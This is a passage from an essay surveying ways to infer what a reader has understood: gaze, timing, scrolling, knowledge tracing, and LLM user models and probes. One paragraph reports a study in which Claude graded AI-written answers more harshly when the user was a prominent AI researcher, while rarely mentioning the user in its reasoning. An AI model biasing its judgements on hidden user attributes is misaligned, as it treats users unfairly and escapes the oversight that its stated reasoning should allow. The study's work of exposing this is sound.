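In one study, 62 adults read nine passages of fiction. For some passages they knew they would have to retell the story, and for others they only had to read. Gaze helped to predict recall in both conditions, and the relationship between the two was similar. A combination of early and late gaze measures predicted recall best in both cases. This is good evidence that the relationship doesn't depend entirely on people preparing for a test.

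The experiment is weaker evidence that a system could follow comprehension during everyday reading. Participants were never tested on the passages they had simply read, so their gaze on those passages predicted how well they recalled other passages. The result therefore concerns a reader's general ability to understand and remember stories. To find out whether gaze shows that someone has understood a particular explanation, researchers would have to let people read it without expecting a test, then surprise them with one. This would work only until participants learned to expect the test.

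## Estimating comprehension from timing, scrolling and answers

Most software that explains things has no eye tracker, but it can record how long a page stays open, how the reader scrolls and where the cursor goes, and it can ask questions. Timing and scrolling data require nothing extra from the reader, but they are weak evidence of whether one person has understood one point. A single answer is usually much stronger evidence, but asking for it interrupts the reader.

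### Time on a passage

The bank employee spent forty seconds on the second paragraph. They might have been working carefully through the rule about short credit histories, but they might also have been reading slowly, interested in the subject or on the phone.

Even in EyeBench's laboratory recordings, reading speed predicted individual answers hardly better than guessing. A browser timer would probably do worse, since it also counts time the reader spends looking away.

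Reading speed reflects how well someone reads in general. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* found that, among people reading English as a second language, words per minute correlated at 0.45 to 0.48 with scores on English tests. The best eye-movement measures reached only about 0.55. Software could therefore use speed to guess a reader's level of English, but not to tell which paragraph they misunderstood.

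Search engine researchers have studied a similar measure, dwell time, as a sign that someone found a document useful. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, gave seven doctoral students laptops that logged their browsing for fourteen weeks. Each week the students rated how useful the documents they had opened were for their tasks. Kelly and Belkin found no general relationship between display time and usefulness, and display times differed significantly between tasks and between people. The measurement was also unreliable. Across 2,776 documents, display times from the laptops and from a server that relayed the pages correlated at only 0.013.

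The study had only seven participants, too few to establish how dwell time behaves in general, but it shows why a fixed cut-off is risky. White and Kelly (2006) tested algorithms that adjusted the cut-off to the task or the user. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that adjusting it to the task improved the results. This makes dwell time a better guide to whether a document is useful, but a reader can be confused by a useful document or fully understand a useless one.

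### Scrolling

Scrolling adds some information about how the reader moved through the text. In *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions*, Gooding, Mak and colleagues (2021) recorded how 518 people in the United States and India scrolled through newspaper articles in a window about the size of a phone screen. Each person read one article simplified for learners of English and a different one in an advanced version. The software logged the position of the text every 100 milliseconds while they scrolled. After reading, they answered three questions on each article.

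People who scrolled more slowly scored higher. Average scrolling speed correlated with scores at −0.35 on the simplified articles and −0.26 on the advanced ones, while total reading time, adjusted for length, correlated at only 0.10 and 0.14. The scrolling correlation on the simplified articles is about as strong as the one gaze models achieved for students reading a long extract about surface tension. But it also compares readers with one another. Part of it may reflect effort, because someone who skims to collect a payment will scroll fast and answer badly. The articles also stayed available during the questions, so the scores partly measure how well people searched for answers.

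Fluent reading can also cause fast scrolling. Participants who reported higher proficiency in English tended to scroll faster, and proficient readers also scored higher. A system therefore needs other information about the reader to distinguish fluent reading from skipping when scrolling is fast.

Scrolling back up was even less informative. The number of upward scrolls correlated with scores at −0.09 and −0.03, and neither correlation was significant. The bank employee's one scroll back to the second paragraph should barely change an estimate of what they understood.

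Scrolling is better evidence about the text than about an individual reader. Gooding and colleagues averaged the behaviour of everyone who had read a given version of a text, about 17 people, and trained a classifier to predict whether that version was simplified or advanced. It reached an F-score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Some of this came from length, since the advanced versions averaged 915 words and the simplified ones 599. The score fell to 0.61 when the scrolling measures were adjusted for length. But adding scrolling to a classifier that already used length and vocabulary raised its score from 0.88 to 0.96. The designers of the bank's explanation could use such averages to find a paragraph that many employees struggle with, though not to identify which employees failed to understand it.

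### Cursors, look-ups and highlights

People often leave the cursor still while they read. With Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR), they have to move it along the line, because all the text is blurred except a small area around the cursor's tip. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) describes how researchers turn the cursor's path into a reading time for each word, such as the total time someone spends revealing it on a first pass. These times correlate strongly with eye-tracking measures. The method also captures skipped words and regressions, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025).

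MoTR, which blurs text except around the mouse pointer, is a cheap way to collect reading times from people at home, but few would accept a blurred explanation at work. Even if it matched an eye tracker perfectly, it would be as weak a guide to individual answers as gaze is. People may also reveal text slowly because they are clumsy with a mouse.

Looking up a word is a more specific signal because it shows which word the reader was unsure of. If the employee looks up "credit history", the next explanation can define it. But a reader may look up a familiar word to check its exact meaning, and someone who confidently misunderstands a word has no reason to look it up. Highlights are harder to interpret because people mark sentences they find important as well as sentences they want to work out later. Neither action shows whether the reader has combined the sentences into a situation model.

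### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software has for decades estimated what students understand from their answers. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that taught students to write short pieces of Lisp code. For each programming rule, the program estimated the probability that the student had learned it, and revised that estimate after every step. After the required exercises, it set more until every probability was at least 0.95.

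The method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), treats each idea as either known or unknown. It has four parameters:

- *p*, the probability that the person already knows the idea
- *t*, the probability that someone who doesn't know it learns it at each opportunity to practise
- *g*, the probability of a correct answer from someone who doesn't know it (a guess)
- *s*, the probability of a wrong answer from someone who does (a slip)

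Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the update in two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule to the answer:

after a correct answer, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer, *q* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

The second step accounts for learning from the exercise itself. In the original version, which assumes that nobody forgets, the new estimate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*.

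Suppose the software estimates a 0.40 chance that the employee has understood the rule about short credit histories. It assumes a 0.1 chance of a slip (a wrong answer from someone who understands) and a 0.2 chance of a lucky guess (a correct answer from someone who doesn't). The employee then answers a question about whether the same two missed payments would have counted as heavily against an applicant with a fifteen-year history. The chance that the employee understands and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that they don't understand but answer correctly is 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. A correct answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.36/0.48, or 0.75, while a wrong answer lowers it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08.

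If *t* is 0.1, the learning step raises these figures to 0.775 and about 0.17. A second correct answer would bring the estimate to about 0.945, just short of the tutor's standard of 0.95, so the employee would need three correct answers in a row.

In the Lisp tutor, 25 students needed an average of 23 exercises beyond the 40 required. The model's predictions of students' accuracy on each step correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.71, up from 0.47 in an earlier version. But students who needed more exercises did worse on a later quiz (*r* = −0.44), although the tutor had brought everyone to the same standard. Corbett and Anderson suggest several reasons, including study habits and the different software used for the quiz. The model also gave every student the same learning parameters, which probably led it to overestimate the students who made the most mistakes.

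Another of their explanations is that students can use everyday knowledge of lists to complete the first exercises without grasping that a Lisp list can contain other lists. The program then raises its estimate that they know the intended rule, when they have learned a different rule that works for those exercises. The bank employee could likewise answer several questions correctly by using the rule of thumb that a long history always helps. Questions where that rule of thumb fails would expose the problem, but more questions of the same kind would only raise the software's estimate of the employee's understanding.

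### Newer models of a learner's answers

Later versions of BKT relax its assumptions. Some allow forgetting, some give each question its own guess and slip probabilities, and some estimate those probabilities from the context of the answer. Another difficulty is that several sets of parameters can explain the same answers equally well. For example, a run of correct answers may mean that people know the idea or that the questions are easy to guess. To address this, Pradhan and colleagues' software estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter, whereas most earlier programs gave a single best value.

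Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) replaces the four parameters of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with a neural network trained on many students' sequences of answers. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares six models on four public datasets, testing each on students who were not in its training data.

| Model | What it uses | AUROC for the next answer |
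|---|---|---|
| BKT | A known or unknown state for each skill | 0.508 to 0.571 |
| Performance Factors Analysis | Counts of earlier right and wrong answers on each skill | 0.623 to 0.711 |
| DKT | The whole sequence of answers, through a neural network | 0.628 to 0.772 |

BKT did poorly here, although other comparisons that Pradhan and colleagues cite found a smaller gap when BKT allowed for forgetting. Counting right and wrong answers captured much of DKT's advantage. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for gaze, because the models are given the next skill and can use differences in difficulty between skills. They also measure how well past answers predict a future one, which is a harder task than judging whether someone understands the idea they have just answered a question about.

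BKT estimates the chance that the person knows the idea, while DKT estimates the chance that the next answer will be correct. With a slip of 0.1, someone who certainly knows the idea has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, so they could never reach a threshold of 0.95 on that chance. In data from ASSISTments, a mathematics tutoring platform, students counted as ready to move on at a threshold of 0.80 in 88.9% of cases under BKT and 11.3% under DKT. A designer who switches between these models therefore has to choose a new threshold.

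General-purpose language models can make the same predictions without special training, though perhaps not as well. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B each student's past results on ASSISTments and asked whether the next answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.69, rising to 0.77 after training on the same kind of data, compared with 0.83 for DKT. Llama's estimates also often moved in the wrong direction, such as falling after a correct answer.

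Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone are inadequate for tutoring, but their experiment supports only a narrower claim. It used Llama 3 8B, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. The model was given question numbers and skill names but not the questions or the students' words, so it could make little use of its ability with language.

In conversation, most of the evidence is in what people write. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes newer methods that estimate mastery directly from tutoring dialogue. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) points out that even a student who knows the material may fail a very hard question, so the difficulty of each question matters a great deal. An everyday chat also starts with no record of earlier answers, and Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) found in *Hey Chat, Can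 You Teach Me?* that larger models alone don't make up for this.

### Asking compared with observing

Bayes' rule puts answers and passive signals on the same scale. This example again uses a gaze estimator with 59% sensitivity and specificity, and a prior of 0.40 for the bank employee.

| Evidence | Its probability if the employee understands | Its probability if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
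| Correct answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Gaze flag | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| No gaze flag | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

It would take six gaze flags in a row to lower the estimate as far as one wrong answer does, assuming the flags are independent. Flags from the same reader and estimator tend to repeat the same errors, so the real number would be higher.

The difference matters most when the software has to act. If it adds a worked example whenever the estimate is below 0.5, the employee here gets the example with or without a gaze flag. Gaze can change that decision only when the prior is between about 0.41 and 0.59, while the answer to one question can change it when the prior is anywhere between about 0.18 and 0.89.

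These ranges depend on the quality of the question. When a question is easy to guess, a wrong answer is much stronger evidence than a correct one. If people guessed right 37% of the time, as RoBERTa did on the STARC questions without the passage, a correct answer would raise the employee's estimate only to about 0.62, while a wrong one would still lower it to about 0.10.

Unlike observation, questions take up the reader's time. If the explanation takes two minutes to read and each question takes fifteen seconds, a question after every paragraph adds more than a third to the employee's time. Questions about the text can partly make up for this by improving comprehension, but people who feel tested by a program may stop reading or stop using it.

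Software should therefore ask questions only when the answer could change what it does next. If the estimate is already 0.95, a wrong answer lowers it only to 0.70, which under the same rule would not change what the software does. Passive signals such as average scrolling data can help identify a hard paragraph, and an employee who passes it in three seconds is a good person to ask.

### Answers given without effort

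An answer is evidence of understanding only if the person tried. To guard against low effort from paid participants, Gooding and colleagues kept each article on screen for at least 90 seconds, offered a bonus for every correct answer and excluded 82 of their 600 recruits because their scrolling showed too little sign of reading. Even so, native speakers of English averaged only 1.18 correct answers out of three, while guessing among four options would average 0.75. Difficult questions may explain part of this, but some people probably made little effort.

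Careless answering weakens the evidence from wrong answers more than the evidence from correct ones. Suppose that 30% of answers to the bank's question are random choices among four options and the other 70% follow the earlier slip and guess probabilities. A correct answer then raises the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.69, slightly less than the original 0.75. A wrong answer lowers it only to 0.20, instead of 0.08. Software that ignores carelessness will give unnecessary explanations to people who understood but clicked at random to get back to work.

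The teaching guide *KT Learning Lab 1* explains that tutoring systems usually count only the first attempt at each question and treat a request for help as a wrong answer. These rules prevent people from getting credit by clicking through the options or asking for hints until the solution appears. They also penalise a careful person who asks for a hint just to confirm an answer, which might teach people not to ask.

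Response time is more useful for detecting careless answers than for measuring comprehension, because the extreme cases are clear. Someone who answers a forty-word question within a second can't have read it, and the software should discard that answer instead of counting it as a mistake. Slower careless answers are harder to detect. Asking for a short typed answer makes a correct guess much less likely, but it takes the reader longer, and a person or program must score it.

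## What a language model infers about the person it talks to

What people write in a conversation is much more specific evidence than a click or a scroll. Suppose the bank employee types, "So missed payments matter less if the history is short?" This shows that the employee has the rule backwards, which is what the explanation needs to correct. A multiple-choice question would reveal that error only if its author had anticipated it.

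### What a conversation gives away

The employee's paraphrase is useful because paraphrasing requires the employee to connect the ideas themselves. Someone who repeats the explanation's wording may remember only the words. A misused term is more limited evidence, since an employee who writes "credit score" for "credit history" may have confused the two or may just be typing quickly. The level of a question also matters. Someone who asks what a credit history is has probably understood little of the explanation, while someone who asks whether a payment two days late counts as missed has probably understood the rule and is checking a borderline case.

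Repeated requests are ambiguous. The employee may ask again because the first answer was confusing, because it missed the point, or to be sure before writing to the applicant. Suppose that 30% of employees who haven't understood the rule ask about it again, compared with 10% of those who have. Starting from the earlier estimate of 0.40, asking again lowers the chance that the employee understands to 0.18, while not asking again raises it only to 0.46. These rates are invented, but not asking again is weak evidence of understanding whenever most confused people don't ask again.

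Research on confusion in LLM tutoring has concentrated on the tutor's reply. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reviews several examples. In a benchmark by Liu, Li and colleagues, LLM tutors often responded to a student's confusion with vague comments or a change of topic. The tutors may have detected the confusion and responded badly, so these results don't show that they missed it. In a dataset by Macina and colleagues, teachers resolved confusion in about 89% of conversations, mainly by asking questions that guided the student. That figure doesn't measure how often teachers notice confusion, so it can't serve as a standard for a confusion detector. A shared task by Kochmar and colleagues rated single replies to mistakes or confusion but left out the student's next message, so it couldn't show whether a reply had worked.

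*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying a student's specific misconception. A fine-tuned LLM generates plausible misconceptions, then the system retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the dialogue. On real dialogues from a tutoring platform, this method beat the baseline models, and fine-tuned models could outperform larger closed ones. Training on examples of students' errors may therefore help more than using a larger model. To build such a system, the bank would need examples of how employees misread credit rules.

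An LLM's judgement that a student has learned something also needs checking against a test. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), an LLM judge calibrated against human ratings scored 81.3% of mathematics tutoring dialogues as successful, but the student solved a held-out problem after only 42.1% of the same dialogues. The student therefore failed the problem after at least 48% of the dialogues that the judge passed. Some of this gap may come from marking, since a student can grasp an idea and still give the answer in the wrong form. But software that stopped explaining whenever such a judge scored a dialogue as successful could often stop too early.

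LLMs can also infer demographic information about a writer. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could do this accurately from essays alone. Most research on how LLMs represent their users concerns traits like these, with much less on what users have understood.

### Stated and internal user models

A stated user model is text, such as a profile or memory file recording that the employee has worked in lending for two years. An internal user model exists only in the LLM's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation. Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, which could use either. The employee can read a stated model and delete the line about lending, but they will still write like someone with two years in the field, and the activations may still reflect that.

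People can read a stated user model without being able to tell how it affects the answers. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address in the model's context. They gave Claude 280 user identities through an email address and a memory file, then set it tasks unrelated to the user, such as grading answers written by AI models. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude's grades were on average 0.11 points out of 10 lower than for ordinary users. Claude was also 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would carry out its stated decisions. These differences are small, but the drop in confidence reached 5.0 percentage points for one researcher, Amanda Askell.

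A second LLM found explicit references to the user's identity in Claude's reasoning in just 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), although it could check only summaries of that reasoning. The memory file contained no instruction to grade more harshly. Claude could also supplement the file with what it had learned in training, and in a separate test it recalled specific achievements of 61 to 71% of the famous users. These results may not apply to the bank employee, who isn't famous, but they show that inspecting a profile isn't enough to learn how a model will use it.

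### Reading an attribute from activations

To find out what an LLM represents internally, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Suppose they want to know whether the LLM represents that a user went to university. They collect conversations with users whose education they know, run the LLM on each one, and record the activations at a chosen layer and position, often the last word or word fragment. In the three models tested in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this produces 4,096 numbers per conversation.

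Let *h* be that list of numbers. The researchers fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for graduates and close to 0 for everyone else. The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on conversations that they kept out of the fitting.

The weights also define a direction in which to shift the activations. While the LLM writes its answer, the researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the size of the shift, and see whether the answer changes. In a toy model with two activations, *h* = (1, 2), a probe with *w* = (0.8, −0.6) and *b* = 0.1 gives a 0.43 chance that the user is a graduate. Adding 2*w* changes *h* to (2.6, 0.8) and raises that chance to 0.85.

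The probe's output had to rise because the researchers moved the activations in the direction it measures. The experiment tests the LLM only if they look at its answers, for example whether it stops defining "credit history". They should also try a random shift of the same size, since any large disturbance can change an answer.

Chen and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to build a dashboard for Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The dashboard displayed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. The probes that read these estimates were 94% to 98% accurate, which seems to show that the model represented its user in detail.

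Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier given short sequences of words or characters from the conversation but no activations. The baseline's accuracy was 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe scored within the baseline's 95% confidence interval, and every probe that Chen and colleagues had fitted for steering scored below the baseline's central estimate. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the words alone were enough to classify them. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

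To put probes on a common scale, Garg calculates how much of the possible improvement over the baseline a probe achieves:

(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Some probes do well on this measure. In one test, researchers trained probes to recognise true statements about which number is larger, then tried them on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes scored 0.97 out of 1, while the baseline scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The probes therefore achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the baseline. The wording that gives away the answer in one dataset was useless in the other, so the probes must have picked up something else. Probes for user attributes need a similar test, where the words that reveal the attribute change between training and testing.

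Holmov and colleagues prefixed ordinary requests with explicit cues about the user and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes reached a macro-F1 score of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts (1 is perfect, and every category counts equally), but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Part of the drop may come from a difference in labels, because the researchers labelled the natural conversations with the LLM's own multiple-choice answers about its user. Even so, a probe trained on prompts that say the user is a graduate may work poorly for a graduate who never mentions it.

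### What the model assumes, and what is true

A probe can describe a user accurately without showing how the LLM will respond to them. If a user has a degree but the model writes as though they don't, a probe that correctly outputs "graduate" would lead us to expect more advanced answers than the user will get.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, define a revealed belief as the user attribute that the model's later answers assume. To measure it, they add a follow-up request to a conversation, such as writing a Wikipedia fact box about the user, and generate several answers. Another LLM then identifies the attribute those answers assume. They then train a decoder, a copy of the original model that receives the original's activations and answers questions about them, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user.

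They tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real chats with survey data about the users. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's predictions matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. This suggests that training probes on facts about users, as researchers commonly do, can miss what the model acts on.

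Asking the model directly gave the right gender 56% of the time. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, asking was right 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice, compared with 47% for the decoder. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But the decoder's 47% is also poor, since most people give one of two answers when asked their gender.

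Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure, because the follow-up request can bias the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. On the real chats, they found only two requests that worked well, and only for gender in the smaller model. A later paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), trains interpretability assistants directly to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

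### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A language model's activations may contain information that has no effect on its answer. Choi and colleagues tested two decoders that were about equally good at reading attributes from the activations but differed in how well they steered the model. When they used the decoder that read one middle layer to shift the activations, the decoder's output changed to the target attribute, but the model's behaviour changed much less. The decoder that read every layer did steer the model.

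Holmov and colleagues got stronger steering by compressing the 4,096 activations into 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that inserting those numbers into a copy of the LLM that hasn't been given the conversation would reproduce the original's answers about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifts based on the compressed version changed 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user to the target answer, compared with 21% for shifts based on the full activations and 13% for random shifts.

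The steering was not very selective, however. When the researchers changed one attribute, the model's answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average. A bank that corrected the model's estimate of an employee's education might unintentionally change its estimate of their income or their trust in AI. Most of these results come from asking the model about the user, and only a few examples, such as a different film recommendation, show a change in ordinary use.

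Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five LLMs and found an internal signal that tracked changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. This is good evidence that the models used the demographic information. Whether the researchers could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

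Researchers have begun to use steering to tailor explanations. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system for eleven audience groups. Its designers used an LLM to extract 1,250 attributes from answers on the question site Stack Exchange, 910 about knowledge and 340 about style. For each group, they steered the model towards the three, five or ten most important attributes of each type. This may produce a suitable first explanation for someone in a known group, but it can't show which members of the group have misread the explanation.

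### Education level and understanding

An inferred education level is a weak substitute for an estimate of understanding. Suppose half the bank's employees have a degree, and 50% of those with a degree understand the rule about short credit histories, compared with 30% of those without one. Before learning anything about an employee, the software would estimate a 40% chance that they understand the rule. A perfect education probe would change this to 50% or 30%. In the earlier example, the gaze estimator changed the estimate by about as much, and one correct answer changed it much more.

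Education also stays the same throughout the conversation. An employee who starts out confused and understands by the end still has the same degree, so the education probe can't detect whether the explanation worked or which paragraph failed. The thirteen attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied include some that can change, such as emotional state, and one for how sophisticated the user's reasoning appears. But these don't show whether the user understood, because someone may understand an explanation and still be frustrated, or reason well and miss the key sentence.

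Choi and colleagues define a user attribute broadly enough to include knowledge of a particular fact, but they mainly evaluate traits such as gender, occupation and religion. To build a probe for understanding, researchers could record people discussing an explanation, test them afterwards, and use the test results as labels. The probe would have to work for users and explanations not in its training data, and beat a baseline given the same conversation. If it only matched the baseline, it might still be a usable estimator, but it would not show that the LLM tracks what its user understands.

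### Correcting the picture, or trusting it

The case for a dashboard is strongest for facts that people know about themselves. An employee with a degree can immediately correct a display that shows they left school at sixteen. Choi and colleagues suggest that reliable readouts could also help block personalisation based on things the user never meant to disclose.

People generally judge their own understanding poorly, so users are much less able to correct an estimate of it. An employee who thinks everything is clear might raise the dashboard's estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 and so switch off the help they need. It would be better to let the employee challenge the estimate by answering a question about the rule.

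Users may also trust a display more than they should. If its probe was trained on facts about users, the dashboard may show the employee's true education level while the model's answers assume a different one. The employee sees a correct entry and has no reason to change it. Defaults cause a similar problem. Holmov and colleagues found that the user representations in all three models clustered tightly around a default user, whom their probes described, with low confidence, as male, European and middle-income. A man in Europe might see this description before he had revealed anything and conclude that the model had inferred his traits accurately. The display should therefore show which entries are based on something the user wrote.

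Corrections can also fail without the user noticing. As with the middle-layer decoder, a user's correction might change the displayed value but leave the answers much the same. To find out whether a dashboard gives people control or only reassures them, researchers could put deliberate errors in the display and give some participants controls that do nothing. If these participants trusted the chatbot as much as those with working controls, their trust would not depend on being able to correct it. Researchers would also need to check whether people with working controls found the errors, and whether fixing them changed the explanations they received.

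## What differences between readers imply

Software that can estimate what one employee has understood still needs a reason to treat that employee differently from the next. Whether it has one depends on why their test scores differ. Statisticians can divide a score on a test about a text into five parts:

score = average + reader effect + text effect + reader-by-text effect + noise

Suppose a loan officer and a new employee each answer ten questions about a paragraph on income and ten about the paragraph on short credit histories.

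| | Income paragraph | History paragraph | Reader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| New employee | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Paragraph's mean | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The overall average is 6. The reader effects are +2 for the loan officer and −2 for the new employee, and the text effects are +2 for the income paragraph and −2 for the history paragraph. Based only on the average and these effects, the new employee should score 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 on the history paragraph. The actual score is 1. The missing point is the reader-by-text effect combined with noise, such as slips and unlucky guesses.

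If the text effect is large, the bank should rewrite the history paragraph for everyone, which requires no user model. If the new employee does badly on every paragraph, asking about their background before they start will probably reveal this more cheaply than an eye tracker. Only the reader-by-text effect gives software a reason to infer understanding while the person reads, because it covers the good reader who stumbles on one paragraph and the beginner who happens to know one topic well. Even this effect is partly predictable, since an employee who has never studied statistics will probably struggle with a paragraph about probabilities. Software should not respond to noise, but it will if it acts on single answers.

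Researchers need several answers from the same person about the same text to separate the reader-by-text effect from noise. OneStop has three questions for each paragraph, but each participant answered only one of them after a first reading. A test that is too easy can also create an apparent reader-by-text effect. If both employees score ten out of ten on the income paragraph, the difference between them will appear only on the harder paragraph.

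### How large each part is

The evidence on the size of these parts is mostly indirect. Text-only baselines give some idea of the text effect because they use no information about the reader. On the three comprehension datasets in EyeBench, the text-only baseline's margin over guessing was between 70% and 86% of the best gaze model's. The models were therefore mostly predicting which questions were hard, and a designer can act on that by rewriting the text.

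The reader-by-text effect could still be large but barely show in eye movements. Even a strong text effect leaves most of the variation in single answers unexplained. In the earlier quiz example, where the text-only predictor reached an AUROC of 0.75, the difference between the easy and the hard question accounts for only 18% of the variance in answers (0.031 out of 0.174). The rest comes from the other effects and noise.

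Readers also differ greatly in how they move their eyes, regardless of how much they understand. In *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension*, Makowski, Jäger and colleagues (2018) recorded the eye movements of 62 physics and biology students reading twelve textbook passages. Their model represents a reader's habits, such as how often the eyes return to a word or jump ahead, how far they jump and how long they rest. After training on eleven passages, it correctly identified the student from their eye movements on the twelfth in up to 91.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% by guessing.

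The same recordings were almost useless for predicting whether a student had answered at least two of three questions correctly. Five models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.56, and none was more accurate than always predicting the more common result. The comparison with identification isn't quite fair, because the identification model had data on every student, while the comprehension models were tested on new students and new texts. Still, reading habits distinctive enough to identify someone can easily mask the small change in behaviour caused by misunderstanding one sentence.

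### One behaviour, several meanings

Rereading can be a sign of confusion or of checking, and skimming can be a sign of neglect or of prior knowledge.

An estimator that ignores these differences can miss a useful signal. Suppose that 30% of new employees who understand the paragraph skim it, compared with 60% of those who don't. Among loan officers, 70% of those who understand it skim, compared with 40% of those who don't. If the initial estimate of understanding is 0.40, skimming lowers it to 0.25 for a new employee and raises it to 0.54 for a loan officer. In a training set with equal numbers of both, 50% of those who understand skim and so do 50% of those who don't, so skimming appears uninformative. These rates are invented, but such cancellation may be one reason gaze models predict comprehension so poorly.

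A reader's goal also changes what their behaviour means. Someone who only wants to know how many payments the applicant missed has good reason to skip the rest. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* describes models meant to distinguish OneStop participants who had seen the question first from those reading for general understanding. The models used one person's gaze over one paragraph and were not given the question.

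| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Reading time per word | 59.0% |
| Gaze and text, first 5% of fixations (about 1.5 seconds) | 77.6% |
| Gaze and text, whole paragraph | 90.3% |
| Gaze and text, whole paragraph, unseen reader and unseen text | 88.2% |

The last row matters most because each participant had the same goal throughout the experiment. A model trained on a participant's data could therefore score well by recognising the person instead of the goal. One weaker model was 71.5% accurate for familiar readers on new texts but only 61.0% accurate for new readers on familiar texts, which suggests that it did this to some extent. The best model can't have relied on recognising the person when both reader and text were new.

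Goals are therefore much easier to detect than comprehension, at least with a laboratory eye tracker and two sharply different tasks. The best model for one isn't necessarily good at the other. MAG-Eye predicted comprehension best on OneStop but detected goals with only 52.1% accuracy. The best goal model was more likely to mistake ordinary readers for people searching for a fact when those readers read quickly before and after the sentences that the question depended on.

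Knowing that an employee is looking for something doesn't reveal what it is, and the models were not designed to identify the question. In a conversation, the employee has often said what they want. If not, the system can ask, which is cheaper than using an eye tracker and gives a more specific answer.

Fast reading can also mean that the person has seen the text before. People who are rereading generally make fewer and shorter fixations, skip more words and look back less often. Meiri, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, tried to detect rereading using 180 OneStop participants, each of whom read ten articles and then two of them again. Their best model distinguished first from repeated readings with 70.2% accuracy from a single recording. Reading speed alone reached 66.6%, so the eye tracker added little. Software that records which pages the employee has opened could usually do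 better than either.

### Comparing readers with themselves

When the models compared two recordings of the same person reading the same paragraph to identify which came first, their accuracy rose to 91.4%, or 87.7% using speed alone. Some of that improvement comes simply from having two recordings to compare. If the scores for first and repeated readings follow normal curves with equal spread, a model that is right 70% of the time on single recordings should order two unrelated ones correctly about 77% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching the person and the paragraph.

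Meiri and colleagues also compared each recording with simulated first readings generated by E-Z Reader, the model of eye movements described earlier, but this gave no consistent or significant benefit. A reader's own earlier behaviour was much more useful than a simulation of a typical reader. However, each pair of recordings came from the same person reading the same text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching the person and how much from matching the text.

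The simplest way to compare people with themselves is to express a measurement in standard deviations from their own average:

*z* = (measurement − reader's average) / reader's standard deviation

Suppose two employees each fixate "history" for 300 milliseconds.

| | Average fixation | Standard deviation | *z* for 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 200 ms | 50 ms | +2.0 |
| Second employee | 270 ms | 60 ms | +0.5 |
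| Both together | 235 ms | 65 ms | +1.0 |

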